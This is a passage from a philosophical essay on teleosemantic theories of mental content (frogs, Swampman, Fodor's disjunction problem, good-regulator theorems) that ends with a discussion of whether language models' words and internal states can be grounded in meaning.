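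The contrast between the groove and a thermostat is less sharp than it looks. A thermostat's strip bends further as the room gets warmer, so its possible shapes also match something, and the heating comes on at the right time because of that match. But the thermostat uses only one point on that scale, and its strip touches the air it responds to. The groove guides the car through a bend the car hasn't reached yet. This is closer to what we ordinarily want from a representation, which is a guide to things that aren't currently acting on us.

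Ramsey's question also applies to functions. Neander argued that cognitive science already relies on normal functions when it assigns content, but Egan challenges this in *The elusive role of normal-proper function in cognitive science*. If Egan is right, functions could set a real standard of correctness even though scientists never need to use it.

| Requirement | Thermostat | Magnetic bacterium | Bee's dance |
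|---|---|---|---|
| Producer and consumer linked by a mapping (Millikan) | Yes, because of its designers | Yes | Yes |
| A relation exploited for an outcome that is robust (Shea) | Probably not, with only one kind of input | Not if the magnetosomes are its only guide | Probably |
| Perceptual constancy (Burge) | No | No | A dance is not a perception, but bees' vision has constancies |
| A role that we can't explain without mentioning what the state stands for (Ramsey) | No, on his view | No | Probably, since the dance works like a small map |

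The bee's dance does well on every standard that applies to it. The theories disagree mainly about simple devices with one sensor and one response.

### Hutto and Myin on truth

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, philosophers who deny that all thinking involves representations, argue that even the bee's dance has no content. They accept that selection can direct an animal's states towards things in its environment, but not that these states can be true or false. A state may have the function of guiding an animal's responses to nectar, they say, without having the function of representing that "things stand thus and so". They think content appears only with social practices such as making claims in a language, and they call the difficulty of explaining it by natural means the hard problem of content.

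Part of their argument is that adding a function to a correlation doesn't make the correlation true or false. Mann and Pain agree, but reply that Millikan's theory doesn't start from correlations. Smoke corresponds to fire because of chemistry, whether or not anyone uses it, whereas a bee's dance corresponds to a place because dancers and followers evolved together. The followers' success has depended on the rule that connects dance to place. A particular dance can break that rule, or satisfy it by luck if a confused dancer happens to indicate a field that contains nectar. So the rule separates correct dances from incorrect ones, even when a correct dance came about in the wrong way.

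Hutto and Myin also require a state to present its object in a certain way. Mann and Pain imagine Fred, who reads that Mark Twain has died and feels only mild interest. Then the grocer tells him that Sam Clemens, a well-loved neighbour, is dead, and Fred is upset. Twain and Clemens are the same man, so Fred's two beliefs are true in exactly the same circumstances. A theory limited to those circumstances seems unable to explain why his mood changed.

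Mann and Pain answer that the beliefs can differ without differing in content. Millikan holds that people have something like a mental file, which she calls a unicept, for each thing they know about. Fred has two files for one man. The file that goes with "Clemens" contains memories of a neighbour, and the other contains facts about an author, so the effect of the news depends on which file it reaches. This explains Fred's behaviour well, but Searle would say that it leaves out how the man seems to Fred, which he called aspectual shape. Still, it is reasonable to seek an account of truth first and leave aspectual shape for later.

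Mann and Pain worry that the remaining dispute may be only about words. Suppose a frog snaps at a passing shadow. Both sides agree that the frog's visual system sent a signal that normally goes with flies, that selection shaped the frog's tongue to respond to it, and that there was no fly. Millikan calls the signal false, while Hutto and Myin say it was directed at the wrong thing and even use functions to explain why it was wrong.

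The frog's signal leads to one response, so we could equally well translate it as "food there" or "snap there", and Millikan accepts that some signals both describe and instruct. By contrast, a person who believes there is a fly in the room might swat it, open a window or do nothing, depending on what else they believe and want. The content of the belief is then separate from what the person does about it. This separation comes in degrees, because an animal might use the same information for two purposes, or for ten. The difference between a heart and a bee's dance seems to be one of kind, because only the dance has alternatives that match alternatives in the world. The difference between the dance and a belief looks more like a long series of additions, though Searle and the phenomenal intentionality theorists would deny that any number of these additions produces real content.

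### Demski's proposal

Abram Demski proposes that a symbol means whatever something has optimised it to reflect accurately. On this view, a symbol has meaning only if some process selects it at least partly for its accuracy. A heart has no meaning because selection favoured it for pumping, not for matching anything.

The formula explains why aboutness runs in only one direction. A natural way to measure how well a map matches a territory is mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

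I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))].

Mutual information is symmetric, so X carries as much information about Y as Y does about X. Suppose that half the items a shop sells are in stock, and that its stock list is right about 90% of the items in stock and 90% of those out of stock. The list carries about 0.53 bits of information about whether an item is on the shelf, and the shelf carries the same amount about the list. Yet only the list is about the other. Demski's explanation is that the clerk corrects the list when the two disagree.

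This works for the stock list, but not in every case. Builders who follow an architect's plan alter the building until it matches the plan. They have optimised the building to reflect the plan accurately, so on a simple reading of the formula the building is about the plan. Demski could limit the formula to symbols, but then we need to know what makes something a symbol. Millikan's consumer would help here. Shop assistants use the list to deal with the shelf, while the people who live in the building don't use it to find out about the plan. The plan itself is more like a shopping list, with the opposite direction of fit, and Demski concentrates on cases where the words have to fit the world. (Whether "optimised" refers to a thing's history or to its present structure is a further question, which Demski discusses in *Teleosemantics & Swampman*.)

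Lies are a harder case for the formula. A man who falsely says "I am very wealthy" chooses his words for their effect on his listeners, not for their accuracy, so by the formula his choice gives them no meaning. But they must mean that he is very wealthy, or he wouldn't be lying. Demski answers that the meaning comes from a larger process. English speakers correct one another's mistakes, write dictionaries and disapprove of liars, and this keeps the word "wealthy" connected with wealth. A word's meaning is therefore always relative to some optimiser, and a group of scientists can give the word "theory" a meaning that other people don't share.

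This is a sensible answer for public languages. It even allows for subjects on which nearly everyone lies, because the words in those lies also occur in honest sentences. But it implies that we can't tell what a sentence means just from what its speaker was trying to achieve. The same goes for some animal signals. Females of certain firefly species copy the mating flashes of another species and eat the males that arrive. Selection favoured the copied flash because it lured males, not because it was accurate. If it still means that a mate is waiting, that is because of the honest flashes that shaped the males' response.

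### Whether strong optimisation forces a system to represent

On all these accounts, a thing can be optimised without representing anything. Even so, perhaps nothing can become very good at a difficult task without representing its surroundings. The best-known argument for this is in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby.

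In their set-up, a system is in some state s, a regulator performs an act r, and the two together determine an outcome z. A good regulator keeps the outcomes as uniform as possible, which means minimising their entropy,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

Suppose an unheated room is at 10 degrees on cold days and 20 on mild days, that the two kinds of day are equally common, and that a heater adds 10 degrees. If the heater never runs, the two temperatures are equally likely and their entropy is 1 bit. If the heater runs only on cold days, the room is always at 20 degrees and the entropy is 0.

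Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators always does the same thing in the same state, so its act r is a function of the state s, r = h(s). If a regulator sometimes produced one outcome and sometimes another in the same state, it could make the outcomes more uniform by always producing whichever was already more common overall. One of the best regulators might still switch between acts that have the same outcome, but that would be a needless complication.

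The title greatly overstates the result. A "model" here is only a regulator whose acts depend on the state of the system in a fixed way, and the proof assumes that the regulator can respond to that state. The regulator needs no memory, internal map or ability to predict. It may even act the same way in every state. If a room were so well insulated that it stayed at 20 degrees without heating, the best regulator would do nothing, so a broken heater would count as a model of the weather. Low entropy doesn't guarantee successful regulation either, since a room that is always at 40 degrees has the same entropy as one that is always at 20. The theorem shows at most that good regulation often requires correlation with the system, which isn't enough for content.

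Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a more informative result in 2025. Their theorem concerns agents that can pursue many different goals, each of which may take many steps. It says that anyone who can observe which actions such an agent chooses for which goals can work out how the agent's environment behaves, to within a certain error. The assumptions are:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
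- The probability that an action leads from one state to another doesn't change over time.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- For every goal in a large class, the agent's chance of success is at least a fixed fraction of the best possible chance.

The proof works by offering the agent choices that amount to bets. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time. We give a robot a goal that requires pressing the button 100 times. It can achieve the goal in two ways, by having the door open at most k times or more than k times, and its first move must show which it is attempting. A perfect robot will attempt "more than k" when k is 50 and "at most k" when k is 90. It switches when k is about 70, so we can conclude that the probability is about 0.7 without looking inside the robot. With n presses, the estimate from a perfect robot is within about 1/n of the truth.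 For imperfect agents, the maximum error is larger but still shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n as n increases.

The result depends on the agent having goals that take many steps. An agent that only has to choose the best next step needs to know that one button opens the door more often than another, but not how often either does. Richens and colleagues showed that we can't infer anything useful about the probabilities from such an agent's choices. This fits the earlier contrast between a signal with a single response and a belief that can serve many purposes.

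The theorem shows that if an agent is good at a wide range of long tasks, its behaviour carries information about how its world works. It doesn't show that the agent contains a state which represents the door. In principle, an agent could consist of an enormous table listing the right action for every goal and situation. We could work out the 0.7 from the table, as we work out a tree's age from its rings, but nothing in the agent would use that number. However, the number of possible goals grows so quickly with their length that no agent of realistic size could hold such a table. A realistic agent would probably have to store facts about the door in some form and reuse them for different goals, which is the kind of use that Millikan, Shea and Ramsey look for. The proof doesn't cover this last step, which is an inference from practical limits.

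## Whether a history of selection fixes what a state means

A system's organisation may allow it to represent something without determining what it represents. According to teleosemantics, the system's history of selection determines this. Fodor argued that such a history can't determine which content a state has when the possible contents always occur together. The Swampman thought experiment, about a man formed by accident, suggests that a creature's states could have content without any history at all.

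### The frog and the lead pellet

A frog snaps at anything that is suitably small, dark and moving, which in a pond usually means a fly. It also snaps at lead pellets. In a blog post on Dennett, Dimen (2025) notes that people call this a mistake, and that Dennett looks for the reason in the frog's evolutionary history, not in its nerves. But whether the frog is mistaken depends on what its visual state represents, and there are at least three candidates:

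| What sets off the state | "Fly" | "Food" | "Something small, dark and moving" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | True | True | True |
| A small, dark, edible beetle walking past | False | True | True |
| A lead pellet rolling past | False | False | True |
| An experimenter's hand | False | False | False |

Fodor asks us to suppose, unrealistically, that the flies in the frog's pond are all small, dark, moving things, and that nothing else there is. A frog that has caught 1,000 flies has then also caught 1,000 small, dark, moving things, and it has the same number of offspring whichever way we describe its diet. So its history seems to fit every column of the table equally well. We could choose one description, but if the content depends on our choice, selection hasn't explained it. This is the disjunction problem again, this time for the theories that appealed to selection to solve it.

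In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor puts the point in terms of intensionality. If all the black specks by the pond are flies, then a mechanism that catches flies also catches black specks. But being selected *for* catching flies is not the same as being selected for catching black specks, just as a belief about Cicero is not the same as a belief about Tully, even though they are the same man. Teleosemantics needs this distinction, and Fodor doubts that selection can provide it.

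### Sober's sieve

In 1984 the American philosopher Elliott Sober used a child's toy to show how a mindless process could make such a distinction. The toy contains large red balls, medium-sized yellow balls and small green balls. Discs divide the inside into levels, and the holes in them get smaller from top to bottom. If someone collects all the balls at the top and shakes the toy, the red ones stay there, the yellow ones settle in the middle and the green ones fall to the bottom.

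The balls that reach the bottom are all small and green, but they get there because they are small. A large green ball would have stayed at the top, and a small red one would have fallen through. Sober says that the toy selects *for* smallness. It also selects the green balls, but only because they happen to be small.

Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, defines the same two notions for living things. There is selection *of* a trait when individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that don't. There is selection *for* a trait when having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better. With hearts, there is selection of both pumping and thumping, but selection for pumping alone. We could confirm this by muffling the noise, which would not harm the animal, or by stopping the pumping and keeping the noise, which would kill it. Similarly, when two genes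 always occur together in nature, geneticists disable one at a time to see which makes the difference.

### Fodor's argument that only a mind could select for something

Fodor was not persuaded. His 2007 London Review of Books essay, *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings*, discusses the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the roughly triangular spaces that always form between arches holding up a dome. We can say that the arches are there to support the dome and the spandrels are a by-product only because an architect intended the arches. Natural selection has no intentions, so Fodor asks whether it favoured polar bears for being white or for matching their surroundings, and says that no version of the theory he knows can determine which.

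He and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini developed the argument in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, sets it out in four steps:

1. If there is selection for one of two linked traits and not for the other, certain counterfactuals must be true. For example, if pumping and thumping had come apart, pumping would have spread and thumping would not.
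2. These counterfactuals can be true only if selection has a mind, or if there are laws about which traits it selects for.
3. Selection has no mind.
4. There are no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends so heavily on the creature and its surroundings.

There would then never be selection for one of two linked traits but not the other. Sober accepts the first and third steps. Against the fourth, he cites a model by the biologist Ronald Fisher. In a randomly mating population where sons and daughters take the same resources to rear, a surplus of males leads to selection for producing daughters. This generalisation supports counterfactuals, and Sober doesn't mind whether we call it a law or a piece of mathematics. He also questions the second step. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini say that mud could cause Napoleon's defeat at Waterloo without any laws about mud. If so, pumping could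 cause hearts to spread without any laws about selection.

In a reply to critics written for the paperback edition, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini protest that the philosophers Ned Block and Philip Kitcher misread them as denying that there is any fact about which of two linked traits causes reproductive success. They reject that view as preposterous. Scientists can find out which trait is the cause, they say, by running experiments and looking inside things, but natural selection can do neither. They argue that it responds only to correlations between traits and reproductive success, and that two linked traits are equally well correlated with that success.

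This reply seems to concede what teleosemantics needs. The toy can't distinguish size from colour either, but it doesn't need to, because size determines which balls fall. Even a breeder's intentions matter less than Fodor suggests. If a breeder means to choose the cleverest dogs but always chooses the largest, the dogs' size explains which ones had puppies.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also object that if "selected for" simply means "caused reproductive success", then we can't explain why a trait was selected for by saying that it caused reproductive success, any more than we can explain why John is unmarried by saying that he is a bachelor. They are right about that explanation. But a theory of functions has to explain why animals have hearts now, not why hearts were selected for. Animals have hearts now because of what earlier hearts did for their owners, and this explanation is not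 true by definition.

They also object that whether a sieve selects for large things or small ones depends on its user, since a cook keeps the fine flour and a prospector keeps the large nuggets. Sober agrees, but points out that the sieve sorts by size in both cases, not colour. He adds that in natural selection no user has to decide what counts as success, because the successful traits are those that lead to survival and reproduction.

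The causal reply therefore works for hearts, but it assumes there are facts about which of a thing's properties caused an effect, and about what would have happened if one property had occurred without the other. Few scientists could do without such facts. The reply also can't distinguish properties that can't occur separately. Every triangle has three sides and three angles, and presumably nothing could be selected for responding to one and not the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that thoughts about three-sidedness and thoughts about three-angledness may then refer to the same property and differ in some other way, for instance in the simpler concepts from which we build them.

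### Why the frog is harder than the heart

Frogs caught flies because flies were small, dark and moving, and benefited because flies were nourishing. Both properties helped cause the selection of the frog's visual system, so neither was a by-product like the thumping of a heart. Asking which property caused the selection therefore doesn't settle whether the frog's visual state means "small, dark, moving thing" or "food".

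Neander showed how general this problem is with the example of an antelope whose haemoglobin changes shape. The new shape takes up more oxygen, which lets the antelope live on higher ground. The pasture there is richer, so the antelope is better fed and has more offspring. Selection favoured the new shape for all of these effects, each of which led to the next. The frog's visual system also has a series of useful effects, and a theory of content has to specify which part matters. This version of the problem, unlike Fodor's, arises even if the pond also contains small, dark, moving things that aren't food.

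Two questions about the frog's ancestors help to separate the candidates:

| Object | Would they have snapped at it? | Would catching it have fed them? |
|---|---|---|
| A moving fly | Yes | Yes |
| A moving lead pellet | Yes | No |
| A fly lying still | No | Yes |

The first question picks out small, dark, moving things, and the second picks out food. In effect, Neander's theory relies on the first and Millikan's on the second. Neither picks out flies in particular, because both questions have the same answer for an edible beetle as for a fly.

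On Neander's theory, the frog's visual state represents something small, dark and moving. It can't represent food, for the same reason that the kimu's brain state couldn't represent the absence of snorf. One drawback is that the frog is then right about the lead pellet, which really is small, dark and moving, although many philosophers had treated this case as a standard example of animal error. The theory still allows for other mistakes, such as when a frog with damage to its thalamus, part of the brain, tries to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own legs. The theory is also limited to perception, so it doesn't explain how people get from seeing small dark things to thinking about flies.

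Millikan holds that the state represents food, because only food explains how snapping benefited frogs. On this view the state misrepresents the lead pellet, but it also represents something to which the frog's eyes cannot respond. The consumer of the state is the mechanism that aims the tongue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that appealing to consumers doesn't solve the problem by itself, because we could say that the mechanism's function is to aim at food, or at small, dark, moving things. The choice between these depends on the requirement that the content explain the consumer's past success, which favours food only if success means feeding the frog. If success meant merely hitting the target, the target's food value would not be part of the explanation.

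Shapiro (1992), in *Darwin and Disjunction*, gives a reason for counting feeding as the success. He replies to Fodor that a representational state solves a problem posed by selection only under some descriptions, and biologists who study foraging need the right description to generalise. A theory of how animals should hunt can treat a frog and a hawk alike if both are looking for food, but not if one is looking for black specks and the other for something brown and furry. This is a good reason for biologists to describe the frog as hunting for food. It is less clear that the argument shows what the frog's visual system represents, since people who study vision have different generalisations to make.

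Others have tried to combine the two answers. Nicholas Agar proposes "small, dark, moving food", which includes every property that helped cause the selection. Manolo Martínez proposes "fly", because being a fly explains both why the things in the pond were small, dark and moving and why they were nourishing. This matches the everyday answer, but it means the frog is mistaken when it responds to an edible beetle, although it gains as much from the beetle as from a fly. Artiga defends a version of this answer in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, where he admits that the objection has led many to think the whole project might be doomed.

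### Accepting that there is no answer

Dennett can treat the frog's signal as he treated the word "glug", and deny that there has to be a fact about which content is correct. On this view, we may call the frog's response to a lead pellet a mistake when that helps explain how frogs live, but not when we are explaining how their eyes work.

This indeterminacy seems acceptable for frogs, since their signal leads to only one response. It would also explain why philosophers have disagreed about the case for so long. Karl Bergman compares the indeterminacy with vagueness. There is no exact number of hairs below which a man is bald, but some men are definitely bald. Similarly, the frog's state might be definitely wrong about an experimenter's hand, while there is no fact about whether it is wrong about a lead pellet.

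The indeterminacy is harder to accept if it extends to people. A person can think that something is a fly, doubt that it is food, and notice that it isn't moving. If there were no fact about which thought was which, it would be hard to explain why the person says one thing and not another. Dennett accepts some indeterminacy even in people. Bergman argues that indeterminacy in what frogs' states mean need not extend to human beliefs and desires, and a person's ability to use the three ideas separately is one reason to agree.

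Papineau once held a similar view, that only creatures with separate beliefs and desires have states with determinate contents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he first identified a desire's content with the effect for which selection or learning favoured the desire. He then took a belief's content to be whatever condition guarantees that acting on the belief will satisfy the desire. If someone who wants food goes to the fridge because of a certain belief, the belief is that there is food in the fridge.

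But this only moves the problem back to desires. The desire for food leads to eating, then nourishment and then children, and selection favoured it for all of these effects. Papineau suggested counting only the most immediate effect that the desire is responsible for, though critics doubt that this removes every ambiguity. New desires are also a problem, because nobody's ancestors gained anything from wanting, for example, to bury a broken iPhone under a magnolia tree. Papineau could say that we build such desires from concepts that already have contents, but then he needs an account of concepts as well as of whole desires. By 2016 he had given up the restriction and thought that simpler animals could have determinate contents too.

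### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends and talks about philosophy. None of them can tell the difference. But he has no ancestors, has never learned anything, and nobody designed him or copied him from Davidson. If functions depend on past selection, then not even his heart has a function. Standard versions of teleosemantics therefore imply that he has no beliefs, perceptions or desires.

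Davidson raised Swampman as a possible objection to his own theory, which made content depend on a person's past but not on natural selection. Many readers find it absurd to deny that Swampman thinks. In *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, Ryder asked colleagues who favour naturalistic theories of the mind why they rejected teleosemantics, and the most important reason was Swampman.

The dispute over Swampman is limited to simple states, such as perceiving a tree. Everybody accepts that his brain has the same chemistry as Davidson's and will move his body in the same way. Most people also accept that he can't remember Davidson's childhood, since he wasn't there, and that he isn't on his way home to his own wife. But teleosemantics also implies that when light from a tree reaches his eyes and he walks round it, he hasn't accurately perceived a tree.

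Consciousness makes this harder to accept. If consciousness depends only on the present state of the body, then Swampman is conscious. When he looks at a tomato, it presumably seems to him that something red is there, and that is already an intentional state. Dretske avoided this conclusion by denying that Swampman would be conscious. Neander and Papineau allow that he might be, but say that a creature can be conscious without representing anything. Horgan and Tienson would regard both answers as desperate, because they think experience itself has content.

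### Four ways of dealing with him

Millikan and Neander accept that Swampman has no thoughts and conclude that our intuition that he does is wrong. They compare it with a mistake people could make about water before its chemistry was known. Water is H₂O, so there can't be water without H₂O, but in 1700 it was natural to think there could be. If thoughts are by nature products of a certain kind of history, then a Swampman with thoughts is impossible too, however easily we imagine him. Some biological categories also depend on history. For example, what makes an animal another's offspring is where it came from, not what it is like.

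Dretske tried to weaken the intuition by imagining that a storm in a junkyard happens to produce a duplicate of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" doesn't move when the amount of petrol changes. The gauge isn't broken, though we want to say it is, because nobody made it to measure anything and so there is nothing it is failing to do. Dretske thinks we should reject our intuition about Swampman for the same reason. The example is persuasive about functions but less so about thoughts, because we have no reason to think that a fuel gauge experiences anything.

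The comparison with water also has a weakness. Being H₂O explains why water boils and freezes as it does, and a liquid with a different structure would generally behave differently. Swampman, however, behaves exactly like Davidson without sharing his history. Millikan can reply that history explains why creatures with such brains exist and why their behaviour so often suits their surroundings, whereas in Swampman's case both are a coincidence. That is true, but most people who say that Swampman wants a drink are trying to explain why he is walking towards the tap, and that explanation doesn't require a history of selection.

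Papineau replies more modestly that teleosemantics is a claim about the actual world, in which the states that have content are in fact products of selection. Perhaps Swampman would have thoughts, but there are no Swampmen, so the theory needn't cover him. Abram Demski similarly says in *Teleosemantics & Swampman* that a case that depends on a near-miracle doesn't matter much for his purposes. But limiting the theory in this way means it explains less. If Swampman could have thoughts without a history, something else would make them thoughts. Our brains would have it too, and history would be how we came to have it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Schulte argues along these lines that admitting even the possibility of a thinking Swampman conflicts with the aim of reducing content to functions.

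Shea holds that a newly formed Swampman has no settled contents but can acquire them through a short history of interacting with his surroundings, as Landau and Keren (2026) report in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. Suppose Swampman reaches for a glass, misses, and tries again with a slightly different movement. Once feedback has stabilised the way he reaches, the states that guide his hand have a function and can misrepresent where the glass is. Landau and Keren think this matters for artificial systems, which have not evolved but do learn.

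Demski suggests something similar, in which Swampman's own brain is the optimiser that brings his thoughts into line with the world. This compromise is attractive because it denies Swampman content only for a while. But it has the odd implication that if he said "There's a tree" as he left the swamp and again an hour later, with the same processes in his brain and the same tree in front of him, only the second remark would express a belief. It is also unclear which of his states would gain content. An hour of reaching and walking might give content to the states that guide his limbs, but hardly to his opinions about Davidson's philosophy.

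### Nanay's functions without history

The fourth response changes the definition of a function. Nanay (2014), in *Teleosemantics without Etiology*, argues that the historical definition is circular, so we should give it up even if we don't care about Swampman. Under that definition, a heart's function depends on what earlier hearts did. But if something counts as a heart because it has the function of pumping blood, the definition uses functions to explain functions.

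Neander and the philosopher Alex Rosenberg reply that we can identify earlier hearts by descent, tracing the line of inherited organs back from the present one and dividing it where selection for pumping began or stopped. This seems to avoid the circularity, so Nanay's argument doesn't force anyone to give up the historical account of function, though his alternative could still be better.

Nanay defines a trait as having the function of doing F if doing F *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. He tests this with the philosopher David Lewis's method of comparing possible worlds, or ways things might have been, and considers only non-actual worlds in which the trait does F. The trait has the function if some relatively close world where doing F helps the organism is closer to the actual world than any where it doesn't help. A heart that skips a beat still has the function of pumping,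 because pumping at that moment would have helped. Swampman's heart has the same function from the start, because pumping blood would help him.

A state then represents something if carrying information about that thing would help the organism. Nanay applies this only to what he calls pragmatic representations, which guide actions directly. To pick up a cup, for example, someone has to represent its position, width and approximate weight. He leaves out beliefs, partly because it is hard to see how a belief about the difference between an iPhone and a BlackBerry could have helped anybody's ancestors. So Swampman can represent the position of a cup immediately, but the theory doesn't cover whether he has beliefs about philosophy.

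The definition also needs a limit on which possible worlds count. If wiggling my ears would kill approaching predators, this would help me, but killing predators is not a function of my ears. Nanay answers that a world where ear-wiggling kills predators is not close enough to ours to count, and that how close a world must be depends on what we are trying to explain. This makes functions depend partly on us, a result many people turned to natural selection to avoid.

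His account doesn't help much with the frog, either. The frog would benefit if its visual state carried information about food, but in Fodor's pond it would benefit equally if the state carried information about flies, or about small, dark, moving things. Removing history allows Swampman's states to have meaning, but it also removes the facts about past causes that Neander and Millikan used to choose between these contents.

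### A sum written in gas

Demski clarifies the choice by distinguishing two senses of "optimised". A thing is *historically* optimised if a process such as selection or training made it the way it is. It is *structurally* optimised if its present structure is what we would expect of something optimised, so we can predict it well by assuming it serves a purpose. For example, we can often predict a chess grandmaster's moves by assuming they are good, without knowing how the grandmaster learned to play. Swampman's brain is structurally optimised to match the world but not historically optimised, at least at first.

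If meaning requires only structural optimisation, Swampman has thoughts as soon as he forms. This view also avoids a regress of optimisers, since the structure's origin doesn't matter. But it implies that accidental arrangements can have meaning. The atoms of a gas constantly rearrange themselves, and the universe contains so much gas that some atoms, somewhere, may briefly spell out "1+1=2". On this view, that arrangement would be a true statement because it looks like one. Requiring historical optimisation avoids this result, but it also means that a newly formed Swampman has no thoughts, since neither he nor the gas has a history of optimisation.

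One might object that the gas doesn't look optimised, because nearly all the rest of it is random. A simplified case supports this objection. Suppose that each patch of gas spells out five characters at random, drawn from the ten digits and ten other signs. There are 20⁵ = 3,200,000 possible strings, and 55 of them are true sums of the form "1+1=2", with single digits throughout. Writing out a string character by character takes log₂ 3,200,000 ≈ 21.6 bits. If we already know that it is a true sum, we need only log₂ 55 ≈ 5.8 bits to say which one, a saving of 15.8 bits. But only one patch in about 58,000 contains a true sum, and saying which patch it is takes log₂ 58,000 ≈ 15.8 bits, which cancels the saving. By the test that Dennett used for stripes of dots, there is no real pattern here.

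Demski considers a defence like this, without the arithmetic, and thinks that it probably fails. He argues that we need to be able to ask what an individual thing means, and that if somebody shows us only this patch at this moment, the assumption that it states a sum works very well. He admits in a footnote that he isn't sure, and that we may need to consider a thing in its context. Context does seem to matter, because whoever shows us the patch has already searched through the others to find it. Demski himself suggests, half seriously, that the optimisation comes from this search. Swampman also differs from the gas because its sum vanishes at once, whereas he goes on avoiding trees and answering questions. The assumption that his brain tracks the world therefore keeps making successful predictions, which after a while would outweigh any difficulty in picking him out.

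That defence makes meaning depend on how long a pattern lasts, which is strange. If "1+1=2" appeared by chance in the cracks of a rock and stayed there for a million years, it still wouldn't seem to mean anything until somebody read it.

A comment under Demski's essay separates the two cases better, using Millikan's distinction between the producer of a signal and its consumer. Swampman's visual system produces states that vary with what is in front of him, and his motor system uses them to steer. The gas has no producer or consumer, and if a person later reads the sum in it, the meaning comes from the reader. The commenter proposes that having mechanisms in these two roles is enough for content, even if no selection or learning put them there.

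This proposal excludes the gas and the rock, and includes Swampman from his first step. It also explains why the two cases seemed so different even though both are accidents. But Millikan used history to determine what the producer and consumer are *supposed* to do, and without history the proposal needs another way to determine this. The commenter concedes part of the difficulty, acknowledging that several possible consumers might fit the same producer equally well.

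Suppose the lightning had produced a frog, and the new frog snaps at a lead pellet rolling past. Its producer and consumer both work, and both have done what their structure makes them do. With an ordinary frog, Millikan could call the snap a mistake because earlier frogs gained from snapping only when they caught food. The new frog has no predecessors, so calling its snap a mistake requires some other basis, such as what would be good for the frog now, what it will later learn, or which description of it we find useful.

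## Whether the words of language models mean anything

A language model has a history of optimisation, unlike a newly formed Swampman. Whether that history gives meaning to the model's words or internal states depends partly on what its training rewarded.

### How the training works

Training starts with a large amount of text, which a program splits into tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers called a vector. It adjusts each vector layer by layer to take account of the tokens before it, then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The error for one prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the error is about 1.61, whereas a probability of 0.5 would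 reduce it to about 0.69. Pre-training changes the model's parameters to reduce the average error.

Engineers then train the model on instructions paired with good responses, and after that on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to give each answer a score r such that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, people would prefer A about 73% of the time. The language model then writes many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For arithmetic or programming, a program can supply the score by checking the result or running the code.

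### The octopus

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They imagined two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who message each other through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus that has never seen anything on the islands taps the cable and learns to predict each person's replies well. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. Small talk goes well. When the other islander describes a coconut catapult, the octopus can say that it sounds like a great idea, because such replies have followed similar messages. Then the islander reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

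The bear example is now weak support for the argument, because language models give sensible answers to questions of this kind, having learned from far more text than two islanders could write. But Bender and Koller also gave a reason that doesn't depend on performance. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate, and the octopus receives only the expressions.

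It helps to separate what a language model's words mean, whether its internal states represent anything, and whether it understands anything. A photocopy of a book contains meaningful words, though the copier represents nothing that the book is about. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that cells in the visual cortex can represent edges without understanding them. They argue that some of the internal states of language models have content, and that the words those states help to produce have meaning as a result, but they don't claim that the models understand anything.

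### Five kinds of grounding

The programs that Harnad discussed in 1990 manipulated symbols with arbitrary shapes. A language model's vectors are less arbitrary, because words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. But being near the vector for "puppy" doesn't connect the vector for "dog" with dogs, so Harnad's question returns as what Coelho Mollo and Millière call the vector grounding problem. They found that researchers use "grounding" for five different things:

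- Referential grounding connects a representation of dogs with dogs.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it with other internal representations, such as those of how dogs look and sound.
- Relational grounding connects it with other words, such as "pet" and "furry".
- Communicative grounding is what two speakers achieve when they make sure they are using "dog" in the same way.
- Epistemic grounding connects the word with a store of facts about dogs.

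They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. The other kinds connect one representation with another, which leaves unexplained how the second came to be about anything. (Logical words like "and" may be an exception, since their meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they allow.) This argument is slightly unfair to Harnad, whose detectors respond to actual horses, though he didn't explain what makes a response correct. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

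Coelho Mollo and Millière use an imagined model to show that sensory data are not enough for grounding. The model is trained on "sensorigraphs", a collection of sensory records much larger and richer than any existing set of images and captions. Like a text model, it would learn from stored data without acting on anything. It would learn which sensory patterns go together, but we could still ask what makes any of its vectors about dogs. The example doesn't show that a body is unnecessary, since what matters might be acting and getting things wrong, which this model never does. To show that, they need an example of grounding without a body, and they think that ordinary chatbots provide one.

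### Testimony and feedback

*The Vector Grounding Problem* takes from teleosemantics two conditions for a state to have meaning. The state must carry information about something in the world, and a process of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. The version published in a philosophy journal in 2026 keeps both conditions and argues that models can meet them without images or a body.

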